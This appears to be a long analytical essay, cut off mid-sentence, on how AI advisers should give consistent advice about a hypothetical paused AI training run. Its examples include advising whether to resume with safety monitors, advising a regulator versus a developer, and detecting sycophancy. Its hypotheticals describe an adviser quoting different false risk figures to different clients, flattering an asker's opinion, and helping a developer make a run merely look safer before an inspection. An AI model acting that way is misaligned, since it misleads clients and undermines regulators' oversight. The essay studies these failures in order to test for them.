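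But permissible choices can together lead to a bad result. Suppose the developer has booked the monitors and asks whether to hold or resume with them, quoting the chances of an incident. The adviser recommends holding, so the developer cancels the monitors. That afternoon, a colleague asks whether to hold or resume without monitors, quoting the chances of no incident, and the adviser recommends resuming. Either recommendation would have been permissible by itself, but together they led the developer to resume without monitors, which is worse than resuming with them, however bad a delay would be.

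A person can avoid making a series of choices that together produce a bad result by remembering what they have already turned down. According to McKenzie and colleagues, a rational way of making arbitrary choices must depend partly on past choices. A language model that answers each question in a new session can't take past choices into account, so it is particularly likely to give recommendations that together produce a bad result.

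### Bermúdez's stronger claim

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further. The student in Fisher's example didn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man, but Bermúdez argues that even someone who knows that two frames describe the same two options can rationally prefer one option under the first frame and, at the same time, the other under the second.

Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, explains how frames can shape preferences. People often value things by their similarity to other things they value, and the similarities they notice depend on the frame. Genetically modified crops resemble traditional plant breeding if one thinks about how scientists produce them, but resemble the practices of a monopoly if one thinks about contracts that oblige farmers to buy new seed every year. Frames also affect emotions. A landslide caused by climate change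 moves people differently than an obligation to future generations does.

Bermúdez also adopts an example from one of his critics, the philosopher Daniel Dohrn. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean can give himself up to save a man who faces punishment for Valjean's past offences, or keep silent and go on supporting a town that depends on him. He prefers serving the community to saving one ruffian, but he also prefers taking responsibility for his past to letting an innocent man suffer in his place. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and considers them rational when the situation is complex enough to deserve a complex response and no single frame can adequately capture it. Herb's situation presumably doesn't meet this condition, because he was an investor who wanted only the highest return.

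Critics reply that Valjean isn't limited to framed preferences. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that both frames describe the same outcome, so they can think about the outcome itself. This undermines the idea that their preferences apply only to framed versions of it. Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences about whole outcomes with preferences about aspects of them. On their view, Valjean likes one aspect of giving himself up and dislikes another, so he faces an ordinary trade-off.

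Bermúdez answers this kind of objection by arguing that some reasons have force only within a frame, so stepping back to consider the outcome neutrally would weaken them. In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn replies that this shows only that such reasons will not influence a preference formed neutrally, not that preferences themselves depend on frames. Dohrn also finds it unclear whether Bermúdez means that people would in fact stop feeling the force of these reasons or that they would be wrong to ignore them.

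The critics seem right that Valjean can ask himself which act he prefers, all things considered, but he may not find an answer. If he still has no preference after considering everything, his ranking is incomplete, and nothing requires him to prefer each act to the other. Sher and McKenzie recast Bermúdez's examples in roughly this way, as conflicts between two schemes of valuation. They agree with him that people may need to see such a decision from both perspectives to understand what is at stake. This more modest view explains why either choice can be permissible without requiring preferences to reverse.

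Bermúdez also concedes that quasi-cyclical preferences are unstable when a person has to act. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that the person then settles on one set of preferences, so they are no longer quasi-cyclical. Dohrn suggests instead that the person acts on whichever frame happens to be prominent, which makes the action look accidental. Bermúdez replies that a frame can become prominent for good reasons. Someone who resists a temptation may have spent years learning to think of it as a test of self-control instead of a choice between a pleasure now and a benefit later.

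That is a reasonable defence of a person with a considered plan for their life, but it doesn't apply to a language model whose frame comes from whatever the user happened to type. Bermúdez's own account requires an observer to know why a frame became prominent before judging the action rational. If it became prominent because the prompt quoted one percentage rather than its complement, the resulting advice is as accidental as Dohrn feared.

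### What an adviser can do that a chooser cannot

The developer has to do something with the run, and putting off the decision amounts to holding. An adviser doesn't have to name an option. It can report that the answer depends on the cost of delay and say where the answer changes:

*Hold if three months of delay would cost less than 15 units, and resume if it would cost more.*

This advice is correct under both wordings of the risk, and it gives the developer everything the calculation can provide. An adviser that confidently says "hold" under one wording and "resume" under the other makes an error, because it claims each time that one option is better, and neither claim is justified until it is settled how bad a delay would be. The developer could hold or resume without error, because choosing an option doesn't require claiming that it is better.

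An adviser that confidently says "hold" every time makes the same unsupported claim, but a test that counts flips won't detect it. In FrameBench-HPS, nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and "uncertain" may often have been the right answer. But if it was right because the user's values didn't settle the question, it was right under both wordings.

The switching point also makes the advice easier to test. If p is the chance of an incident on resuming and q the chance on holding, the two options are equally good when

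d = 100 × (p − q)

With chances of 20 and 5 per cent, this gives a switching point of 15. The monitors lower p to 19 per cent and the switching point to 14. They don't settle whether to hold, but the adviser should now report 14, and one that still reports 15 has missed a change. An evaluator can also narrow the range of disagreement. If everyone puts the loss from delay between 10 and 14, holding without monitors loses at most 19, against 20 for resuming without them. The adviser should then simply recommend holding, and answering "it depends" would be evasive.

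### Clients who want one answer

A client might reasonably object that this isn't much help. People often ask for advice because they can't resolve the conflict themselves, and a manager with an hour to decide may not know what a loss of 15 units means.

The adviser can meet part of the objection by turning the switching point into a question that the client can answer. A serious incident counts as a loss of 100 units, and holding reduces its chance by 15 percentage points, so the adviser can ask whether avoiding three months of delay is worth a 15-point increase in the chance of a serious incident. The developer should resume if the answer is yes and hold if it is no. The client still has to make a value judgement, but a much narrower one than the original question required.

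Some clients will still want the adviser to choose. It can then pick an option and say that it isn't claiming this one is best. The need for a single answer doesn't justify letting the wording determine the pick, so a fixed rule would help. One such rule is to leave things as they are when the reasons don't settle the choice, which for a halted run means holding. The adviser could even toss a coin, as long as the wording doesn't affect the odds and the adviser remembers the result if the client comes back.

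A better objection is that the client's wording may reveal the client's values. A developer who writes about incidents may care less about delay than one who writes about smooth restarts, and a good adviser would notice. But the wording would have to show whether the cost of delay is above or below 15, which is a lot to infer from one phrase when the adviser could ask. Society also bears the cost in this case, so the developer's view of it isn't the only one that counts.

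### Advice that survives every frame

A user may have only a model's recommendations, without the probabilities or the switching point. Economists face a similar problem when they judge what is good for consumers whose choices vary with the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping the part of a person's choices that never varies. In their terms, x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

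The same idea works for advice. In the notation of Salant and Rubinstein, c(A, f) is now the option that the adviser recommends from the set A under the frame f. Then x P\* y if

c(A, f) ≠ y for every admitted pair (A, f) in which A contains both x and y

Suppose an adviser gives the following recommendations when the cost of delay is in dispute.

| Options in the question | Prompt quotes chances of an incident | Prompt quotes chances of no incident |
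|---|---|---|
| Resume, hold | Hold | Resume |
| Resume with monitors, hold | Hold | Resume with monitors |
| Resume, resume with monitors | Resume with monitors | Resume with monitors |
| All three | Hold | Resume with monitors |

The adviser never recommends resuming without monitors when monitors are available, so monitored resumption is unambiguously chosen over unmonitored resumption. Holding is not ranked against either. The user can therefore conclude that the developer should use the monitors if it resumes, and can disregard the rest. The expected losses, which the user never saw, gave the same ranking.

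The relation cannot contain a cycle, provided that the adviser has to recommend something from every finite set of options. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, the adviser could never recommend any of them when all three were available. Also, no option in a set unambiguously beats one that the person would choose from that set in some admitted circumstance. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other relation with this property makes fewer distinctions.

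The relation ranks fewer options the more choices vary. Bernheim and Rangel consider a shopper whose willingness to pay changes after seeing an arbitrary number (an anchor). Combinations of goods that the shopper would reject under both the lowest and the highest anchor are clearly worse than the current one, while those acceptable under only one of the two remain unranked. As the anchor's effect shrinks, fewer combinations remain unranked, until the ordinary theory of choice applies.

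The drawback is that adding a frame can only remove comparisons, because a comparison has to hold in every frame. Suppose someone adds a prompt that describes the monitors as spies, and the adviser then recommends resuming without them. That removes the last remaining comparison, so the relation no longer ranks any of the options for the paused run. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if every conceivable circumstance is included, inconsistencies might make choices essentially useless as a guide. They would leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the person.

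Somebody must then decide which prompts are manipulative and which features of a prompt belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that another person makes the decision. A red car remains red whoever chooses it, so its colour is a feature of the option, whereas the moment of choosing is part of the frame. By this test, any loss from delay is part of the options and the wording of the prompt isn't. The test would apparently also exclude Maurice's cowardice from the options, since staying home isn't cowardly when somebody else made the decision. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line elsewhere, and their method works wherever they draw it.

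Bernheim and Rangel's method treats people's choices as a guide to their welfare because the choices are their own, but a model's recommendations have no such authority over the user. In the original paused-run case, where delay loses 10 units, holding is better than resuming by 5 units. If a model's recommendation switches with the wording, the method leaves the two options unranked. If the model wrongly recommends resuming under every wording, the method unambiguously favors resuming. A user can therefore compare frames to find which parts of the advice to disregard, but the rest may still be wrong.

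## Advice to a regulator and advice to a developer

In the second variant of the paused-run case, the public authority that regulates the developer asks the question. The run and its safeguards are the same as before, but the regulator has different powers and perhaps different aims, so advice that suits the developer may be useless to it. To judge whether the two recommendations ought to differ, an evaluator can compare them part by part.

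### What goes into a recommendation

| Input | Example from the paused-run case | May it vary with the client? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and probabilities | Resuming carries a 20 per cent chance of an incident | Only if a client supplies evidence |
| Option set | The developer can resume, and the regulator can inspect | Yes |
| Aims | Reducing everyone's losses, or only the developer's | Yes, if the adviser states which aim it is serving |
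| Duties of office | The regulator must hear the developer before acting | Yes |
| Private information | Test results that the developer has not published | Yes, where the adviser has been given it |
| Expected reactions of others | The developer will resume if left alone | Yes, because clients face different people |

The first row is the strictest because the chance of an incident depends on the run and its safeguards, not on who is asking. A client's test result can change the adviser's estimate, but the same result should change it by the same amount if someone else supplies it.

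It is less obvious how advice should account for expected reactions. The developer chooses its own next move, but the regulator has to predict it, so that move should enter the advice to each differently. The prediction itself shouldn't change with the client, so an adviser that tells the regulator the developer will probably resume should tell an insurer the same.

### What each client is able to do

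In their textbook, Weimer and Vining advise policy analysts to keep in mind the range of actions available to the client. A developer can halt its own training run, as OpenAI did in September 2026, and restart it later. A regulator has to act through the developer, using whatever powers the law provides.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information from a model's provider. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to a recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, independent experts should be able to evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission's guidance explains that the rules apply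 to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established.

Article 93 does not list halting a training run among its measures. They mostly concern models on the market, and a model still in training may not have reached it. It is a legal question whether a request to reduce a risk could cover the run, and an adviser that simply told the Commission to "hold for three months" would have skipped that question. The regulator in the paused-run case has simpler powers than the Commission.

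The European Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, and providers have procedural rights. A developer can pause its own run without such an evaluation. An adviser may therefore be right to recommend a slower course to the Commission than to a developer, but the Commission's duty to evaluate first doesn't change how likely an incident is.

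### One set of facts, three recommendations

The original calculation assumed a developer that wants to minimise society's total loss. It should hold, with an expected loss of 15 instead of 20. Now consider a self-interested developer, which counts only what it would lose itself. An incident would cost it 30 units, and three months of delay would cost it 10. Its expected losses are

- resume now: 0.20 × 30 = 6
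- hold for three months: 0.05 × 30 + 10 = 11.5

By its own standard, the developer should resume, because it bears the whole cost of the delay but less than a third of the cost of an incident.

A regulator that faces this developer and wants to minimise the total loss has three options. It can do nothing, in which case the developer will resume. It can order a three-month hold, which adds 2 units of loss for enforcement. Or it can order an inspection that only a regulator can impose. The inspection cuts the chance of an incident to 10 per cent, but adds 3 units of loss by delaying the run and 1 unit for carrying it out.

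- do nothing: 0.20 × 100 = 20
- order a hold: 0.05 × 100 + 10 + 2 = 17
- order an inspection: 0.10 × 100 + 3 + 1 = 14

The adviser should therefore advise the public-minded developer to hold and the regulator to inspect. If it accepts the self-interested developer's aim, it should advise that developer to resume. It has told all three that resuming immediately carries a 20 per cent chance of an incident, but its recommendations differ because the three have different aims and options.

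The two developers would also respond differently to new evidence. If p is the chance of an incident on resuming, the public-minded developer should hold when p exceeds 15 per cent. The self-interested developer should hold only when 30p exceeds 11.5, that is, when p is above about 38 per cent. An adviser that revised its estimate from 20 to 30 per cent should leave its advice to both of them unchanged.

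The regulator's best choice depends on which developer it expects to face, even if the run and the regulator's powers stay the same. Suppose carrying out the inspection added 3 to the expected loss instead of 1, bringing the total to 16. With the self-interested developer, inspecting would still be better than ordering a hold, which has an expected loss of 17, or letting the developer resume, which has one of 20. But the public-minded developer would hold without being told to, for an expected loss of 15, so the regulator should leave it alone.

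### Telling each client a different risk

Now suppose the adviser tells the public-minded developer that resuming carries a 10 per cent chance of an incident, but tells the regulator the chance is 30 per cent. Neither client has supplied any evidence. The developer compares an expected loss of 10 from resuming with 15 from holding, and decides to resume. If the inspection halves the risk, the regulator compares expected losses of 30 for doing nothing, 17 for ordering a hold and 19 for inspecting, and orders a hold.

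The true chance is 20 per cent, so the adviser has misled both clients, although each recommendation follows from the figure the adviser gave that client and may sound sensible to them. The regulator's expected loss is 17, and an inspection would have reduced it to 14. The two false figures average exactly 20 per cent, so an evaluator who pooled the adviser's forecasts would find no bias. The evaluator would have to compare what the adviser told each client to find the error.

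Human experts do something similar. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, though not every expert was biased. According to UVA Health, experts' scores on these scales usually differ by only a few points, but most opposing pairs in this experiment differed by more than chance could explain.

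Court records alone could not have shown this, because they can reveal that experts are partial but not why, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out. Lawyers might, for instance, hire experts who already lean their way. Deceiving the experts about their client ruled out that explanation. Researchers call the effect adversarial allegiance, and *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that it may come partly from feeling part of a team and partly from paying too much attention to evidence that supports the team's case.

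Professional rules forbid engineers from slanting a report in favour of the client. Vera (2018), in *An Engineer's Duty to Provide Independent Opinions*, imagines a collision between a red and an orange vehicle. The drivers, their lawyers, the insurers, the police or a court might hire an engineering firm to report on it. If the driver of the orange vehicle hires the firm, it still owes the court an objective opinion, as all expert witnesses do. The driver can decide what to do with the report, but the firm's account of the collision should be the same whoever pays for it.

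### Different evidence and different positions

An adviser can properly give two clients different probabilities if they have given it different evidence. Amartya Sen's idea of positional objectivity helps explain why. In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), he argues that a claim can depend on the observer's position without being subjective. For example, if someone says that the moon looks small from here, anyone else in the same place could confirm it.

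Sen applies this to probability using the example of a tossed coin. You have seen how the coin landed, but your palm hides it from me, so I should give heads a 50 per cent chance. My estimate is right for anyone in my position, but yours is better because you can see more. Sen calls a view "trans-positional" if it draws on several positions and goes beyond them.

In the earlier version of the paused-run case, an incident had a 10 per cent chance if containment was strong and a 30 per cent chance if it was weak. If the developer shows the adviser conclusive private tests that containment is strong, the adviser should tell it 10 per cent. If the regulator asks in a separate session and has no access to the tests, the adviser should say 20 per cent. Telling the regulator 30 per cent would require evidence that containment is weak. Such evidence would contradict the developer's tests, and the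 adviser should then recommend that the two sides compare their findings before anyone relies on either.

How a client gathered its evidence also matters. Sen reports that Kerala had the longest life expectancy of India's states, at over 70 years compared with a national average of 57, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Its people were more literate and saw doctors more often, so they noticed more of their illnesses. Similarly, a developer that tests its safeguards thoroughly may report more faults than one that hardly looks. An adviser that counted faults without accounting for how hard each developer had searched would favour the less thorough one.

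Positional objectivity could excuse anything if the description of a position included too much. A terrified man mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun. Anyone exactly as terrified might make the same mistake, so his observation is objective if the position includes how terrified he is, but not if the position is just that of someone who meets a man with an umbrella in good light. Sen makes a similar point about a society that keeps women out of skilled work. Living there may explain why somebody believes that women lack the skills, but other people who live there can and do believe otherwise.

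The same test applies to the regulator's 30 per cent. If being a regulator were enough to justify that figure, every competent regulator with the same file would have to reach it. If only a regulator who is also nervous and wants support for a decision already made would reach it, the figure reflects the client's state of mind and is not evidence about the run.

Whether to gather more evidence can also depend on the client. Suppose containment is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each client could find out for certain which it is. Holding leaves a 5 per cent risk either way, and the inspection halves whatever risk there is.

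| Client | Expected loss without finding out | Expected loss after finding out | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-minded developer | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Self-interested developer (own losses) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Regulator facing the self-interested developer | 14 | 13 | 1 |

The public-minded developer would resume if containment was strong, losing 10, and hold if it was weak, losing 15. The self-interested developer would resume in both cases, so an adviser could reasonably tell it that further tests would not affect its decision. The regulator would inspect if containment was strong, losing 9, and order a hold if it was weak, losing 17. An adviser could reasonably tell the regulator to request the test records if doing so added less than 1 unit of loss. The developer may have no reason to produce those records, which is also a reason for regulators to have the power to demand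 documents.

### Reasons that belong to one agent

In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) asks whether two people who face the same situation and agree about the values at stake could reach different verdicts about what they ought to do. Thomas writes that the first response must be that they can't, because reasons for action depend on values.

The distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons offers a way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains it with Thomas Nagel's approach, which looks at the general principle behind a reason. Suppose you should phone a friend because it would make somebody happy. The principle is that anyone has a reason to do what makes someone happy, and phoning an equally lonely stranger would serve as well. This reason is agent-neutral. But if it matters that she is your friend, the principle becomes

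*For any person p, if an act would make p's friend happy, p has a reason to do it.*

The condition now mentions p, the person who has the reason, which makes it agent-relative. The same principle applies to everyone, but whom they should phone differs from person to person. Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms, described an agent-neutral theory as one that gives everyone the same aims.

Minimising society's total loss is an agent-neutral aim. The public-minded developer and the regulator share it and still get different advice, because they have different options. Minimising one's own losses and doing the duties of one's office are agent-relative aims. An evaluator can apply a principle such as "each body should follow the procedures that bind it" to both clients and expect different recommendations. The difference is not a sign of inconsistency, because the principle is the same for both.

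Agent-relative reasons needn't be selfish. Sen discusses the common view that killing somebody is worse than failing to prevent a killing by someone else. He argues that the killer and the bystander may also evaluate the resulting state of affairs differently. Macbeth can't regard Duncan's death as others can, because he caused it. A developer might similarly give extra weight to an incident in its own run. Holding lowers the chance of an incident by 15 percentage points but loses 10 units through delay. The developer would therefore hold if it counted an incident as a loss of more than about 67 units, instead of the 30 it would bear, because 0.15 × 67 is slightly more than 10.

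### Whose side the adviser is on

People who advise governments have long disagreed about their role. Behn, in *Policy Analysts, Clients, and Social Scientists*, holds that policy analysis requires a client, because it should help somebody with a particular decision. Jenkins-Smith (1982), in *Professional roles for policy analysts*, describes three ways in which analysts see themselves. Weimer and Vining call these the objective technician, who predicts consequences and leaves the choice of values to the client; the client's advocate, who argues for the client's position; and the issue advocate, who uses the work to promote their own cause. *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* instead describes a continuum from analysts driven by facts and models to those driven by values.

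The technician's role seems right for the first input but too narrow for the others. Giving useful advice includes taking on the client's aims. An adviser that gave the regulator a list of probabilities, without asking what the regulator could do or was trying to achieve, would leave most of the work undone.

A client's advocate may exploit uncertainty in the evidence. If the evidence supports any figure from 15 to 25 per cent, an advocate could quote 15 to the developer and 25 to the regulator. Each figure is defensible by itself, so this is harder to catch than the invented 10 and 30. The adviser can avoid this by giving both clients the whole range.

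An issue advocate might use the same freedom to slow AI development by telling every client 25 per cent. Comparing its answers to different clients would reveal nothing wrong. A human analyst who did this would do limited damage, since clients can consult somebody with other views, but one language model may advise thousands of organisations, including both sides of a dispute.

**Serving a client at others' expense.** The self-interested developer asks for advice that serves its own aim. If society's losses include the developer's, other people bear 70 of the 100 units lost in an incident. Resuming saves the developer 5.5 units on average, while everybody else loses an average of 0.15 × 70 = 10.5. Should the adviser help?

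Most business advice helps one party and does some harm to others. A bakery that cuts its prices takes customers from the bakery next door, and few people would want an adviser to refuse to help with that. Competitors have accepted that risk, and customers benefit from the lower prices. But people harmed in an incident may not have accepted any risk and may not know about the run. The case for refusing is stronger when the harm to others is greater and when they are less able to protect themselves.

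The adviser should at least state whose losses it has counted. It can accurately say, "Resuming minimises your own expected loss, but it shifts about 10.5 units of expected loss to others." If it says only "You should resume", it makes an unstated moral judgement that it hasn't defended. Whether it should also refuse to help with the restart depends on its duties to third parties, and comparing answers can't settle that.

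Comparing the advice given to each can still show whether the adviser applies its policy evenly, because regulators have private aims too. Suppose an official will be blamed for an incident but not for delay, and asks only how to avoid blame. Ordering a hold gives the lowest chance of an incident, 5 per cent, but leaves society 3 units worse off than an inspection would. If the adviser lectures the developer about its selfish aim but helps the official without comment, it needs to justify treating them differently.

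A human consultant usually can't work for both parties to a dispute. The ethics board of the NSPE, the professional body for American engineers, considered the case of an engineer who was paid to advocate for a private interest in open conflict with the opinions of the county's engineers. The board found that he was on both sides of a divided issue. It distinguished him from engineers in private practice who also consult part-time for municipalities, because their loyalties weren't divided.

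A model that answers each client in a separate session and remembers neither can't pass the developer's secrets to the regulator, so divided loyalty is less of a problem for it. Like a public library, it can serve both sides. If it gives them the same facts and helps each with a legitimate aim, it is hard to see who has been wronged.

However, some kinds of help would defeat the other side's purpose. If the developer asks how to prepare for the inspection, the adviser can help it find and fix faults, which the regulator also wants. But advice that only makes the run look safer leaves the chance of an incident at 20 per cent, while the inspection still adds 4 units to the expected loss. The total is 24, which is worse than if the regulator had done nothing.

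Consistency requires a model to tell the developer and the regulator the same thing, but this creates a less visible danger that both will rely on the same error. When they hire different experts, one expert may notice what the other overlooked. If both ask the same model and it has underestimated the risk, their agreement will look like confirmation even though neither has received a second opinion.

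### The cross-role test

An evaluator can check for improper influence by asking what each party should do and varying who asks. Let R(a, t) be the action that the adviser recommends for party t when party a asks. The cross-role test requires that, for any two askers a and b with the same evidence,

R(a, t) = R(b, t)

What the regulator should do must not depend on whether the regulator or the developer asks. It can, of course, differ from what the developer should do. In the version with the self-interested developer, the answers should be:

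| Who asks | Which action best serves the developer's own aim, if the regulator does nothing? | Which action should the regulator take to minimise total loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Resume | Inspect |
| The regulator | Resume | Inspect |

The answers should match down each column but not along each row. An adviser that tells the developer "the regulator should do nothing" and tells the regulator "you should order a hold" fails, whichever answer is closer to the truth, because its advice about the regulator depends on who asks. An adviser that recommends a hold to everybody is stable but doesn't change its advice where it should.

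This test is based on Sen's requirement that other people could make the same observation from the same position. In an abstract for the *Journal of Philosophy*, Sen calls one requirement on moral evaluation "authorship invariance" and argues that combining it with position relativity makes judgements from a position compatible with objective values. In the cross-role test, the position is that of the party that has to act, and the author of the question is the party that asks it.

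The cross-role test also avoids a difficulty with general principles, because it compares two answers about the same regulator in the same situation. Some philosophers, called particularists, deny that a reason in one case must be a reason in another. The pleasure a phone call would give a friend is usually a reason to make it, but perhaps not if he would be taking pleasure in your misfortune. If particularists are right, comparing advice to two different regulators may prove little, because their cases could differ in some further detail that matters.

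"What should the developer do?" may mean what would serve the developer's own aim or what would be best for everyone, and an adviser might reasonably read it differently for each asker. The prompt should therefore state the aim, as the column headings do. It should also say that both parties have the same case file and that somebody else wrote it. Otherwise, the adviser might infer from the developer's question that the developer knows something about the run or is already preparing for an inspection. The evaluator should run each version several times, as in the earlier tests.

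If the answers differ, the evaluator can find the cause by asking the adviser to estimate the chance of an incident in each version, then repeating the test with the chance, the options and the aim all fixed in the prompt. If the difference disappears, the asker's identity was probably influencing one of those inputs. If it remains, the adviser is giving the two askers different answers even though the calculation is the same for both.

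### Experiments with different clients

No published experiment seems to have asked models the same question about AI governance once for a regulator and once for a developer. The closest studies cover foreign policy, welfare budgets, American regulations and personal disputes.

The largest study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models from 2024 on 400 expert-written scenarios. Filling in the blanks left for country names produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must recommend that the country either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. The same text appears with the United States and Mexico in either role, and with pairs such as India and Pakistan.

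The models' recommendations changed with the country they were advising. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, Russia or India. The models usually advised China and Russia to intervene less abroad than the other three countries. Some scenarios suited only some countries, so Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the scenarios common to all five, and the results were largely the same.

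Jensen and colleagues call these differences biases, but acknowledge that the scenarios have no objectively correct answers. A country's name carries information about its army, allies and government, and some of this could justify different advice. An evaluator could test this by using invented countries and stating those facts in the prompt. If the model gave the same advice to two invented countries, one with the army and allies of the United States and the other with those of Russia, but different advice to the real countries, the names would be the likely cause.

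All the models were also less likely to recommend a high level of intervention when the scenario included a limited one. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two options, but mostly recommended threatening force when that was available. An evaluator who compared advice to two governments without checking that both scenarios included the middle option could mistake the resulting difference for favouritism.

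The benchmark's questions are about how a named country should respond. The country varies, but the questions don't specify who is asking, so the benchmark can't test whether advice changes with the asker's role. The same scenarios could be used for such a test.

Advice can also vary too little. *Social Policy of Large Language Models (2026)* describes how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four tended to depart from how European welfare states spend their money, which the study links to housing and youth unemployment being more prominent in public debate than pensions and health care. It also suggests that averaging over the opinions in the models' training data dilutes what is specific to each country. The models seem to have adapted too little to each country, but existing budgets are a doubtful standard, since a government might ask for advice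 because it thinks its own budget is wrong.

*DOCKET (2026)* tests models on comments about proposed US regulations. GPT-5 agreed with labour groups' positions 76 per cent of the time when told to comment as a government body, and 51 per cent of the time when told to comment as an individual. Part of this gap could be justified, because a public body and a private citizen have different aims and duties. But if some of the positions are factual claims, such as claims about how often a type of accident happens, the model's agreement with them shouldn't depend on its role. A better comparison would score factual claims and value judgements separately.

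An evaluator can easily find favouritism that isn't there. An earlier version of the same benchmark seemed to show that models over-represented labour groups. But models write about the same number of claims however many comments a proposed rule has attracted, so when a rule has few comments, their claims are more likely to match any given commenter's. Labour comments were concentrated on such rules. When the researchers shuffled the group labels within each rule, labour still appeared over-represented by a factor of 2.75.

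Two other studies come closer to varying the asker. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models (2026)*, nine models gave their positions on 24 political issues under several kinds of prompt. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the position never changed. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, the researchers asked the question in both languages. They suggest that when asked about the dispute between Turkey and Greece over islands in the Aegean, a model may draw more on Turkish sources if the question is in Turkish and more on Greek sources if it is in Greek. The language is a reasonable guide to which side the asker is on, but it has no bearing on who should have the islands.

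Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They presented each conflict from both sides to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and had the models judge whether the person asking was at fault. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks about the same evening. Klem and Peters counted it as a failure when a model told both people they were not at fault.

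DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43 per cent of the conflicts when tested through its public chat website and in 82.3 per cent when tested through its developer interface. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. The teenager may be entitled to be annoyed and the mother to an evening out, but the models could not answer that neither was at fault. The two versions may also differ in more than the speaker, since each tells the story from one side. A cross-role test with a shared case file would avoid both problems.

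But both figures come from the same conflicts and the same model family, and the gap between them is larger than many of the effects evaluators look for. The chat websites generally did worse on the other forms of undue support for the user that Klem and Peters measured. If a regulator's staff use the website while a developer's software connects to the model directly, they may receive different advice for reasons unrelated to who they are. An evaluator should therefore put both askers' questions through each channel.

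## How far the asker's beliefs and identity should count

The cross-role test gives every asker the same case file, so no asker knows more than another. Real askers often know things the adviser doesn't, and they usually have opinions too. In the third variant of the paused-run case, the developer adds that holding would be a mistake. An adviser that then recommends resuming may be flattering the developer, or it may have learned something from people who know the run much better than it does.

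Sycophancy means giving an asker's opinion more weight than its value as evidence warrants. An adviser that changes its mind when the asker disagrees is therefore not necessarily sycophantic. To tell whether it is, an evaluator needs to estimate how strong the opinion is as evidence.

### What an opinion is worth

An opinion is evidence to the extent that its holder would have been less likely to express it if it were false. In the earlier version of the case where containment is equally likely to be strong or weak, resuming carries a 20 per cent chance of an incident. A developer eager to restart might say "I think containment is strong" 90 per cent of the time when it is strong and 75 per cent of the time when it is weak. The likelihood ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2, which turns even odds that containment is strong into odds of 1.2 to 1. The chance of an incident falls only to 19.1 per cent,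 so holding is still better.

Now suppose the speaker is the developer's safety lead, who ran the tests. She says the same words 80 per cent of the time when containment is strong and 20 per cent of the time when weak, so the ratio is 4. The chance of an incident falls to 14 per cent. Resuming then has an expected loss of 14, against 15 for holding, so the adviser should change its recommendation.

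| What the adviser hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that containment is strong | Chance of an incident | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 1 | 50% | 20% | Hold |
| Eager developer: "I think it is strong" | 1.2 | 54.5% | 19.1% | Hold |
| Eager developer: "I think it is weak" | 0.4 | 28.6% | 24.3% | Hold |
| Safety lead: "I think it is strong" | 4 | 80% | 14% | Resume |

An adviser is sycophantic if it recommends resuming on the eager developer's word. If it still recommends holding after it hears from the safety lead, it has failed to change its recommendation when it should have. Lowering its estimate to 16 per cent on the eager developer's word is also sycophantic, but a test that counts only changed recommendations would not detect it.

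The third row assumes that the eager developer always expresses either doubt or confidence. Its doubts should then move the estimate by 4.3 points and its confidence by only 0.9, because a developer that wants to restart has little reason to invent doubts.

The opinion in the original variant that holding would be a mistake is harder to use because it mixes a belief about the risk with a view about what matters. The self-interested developer from the previous section prefers to resume whenever the chance of an incident is below about 38 per cent. It would call holding a mistake at either 10 or 30 per cent, so its opinion reveals nothing about containment.

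Repeating an opinion adds no evidence either. An adviser that counted each "I think it is strong" as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would switch its recommendation to resuming after the seventh statement.

The adviser usually can't check who is typing. If some of the people who claim to be the safety lead are really eager developers, the opinion justifies resuming only when more than about 87 per cent of those claims are true. An adviser that isn't that sure can recommend holding until somebody produces the test records. If it already has the records, the safety lead's opinion should count for a ratio of less than 4, because the records contain part of what she knows.

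### Measuring the excess

These ratios are invented, and an evaluator rarely knows the real ones. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get around this by taking the probabilities from the model itself. Their method has four steps:

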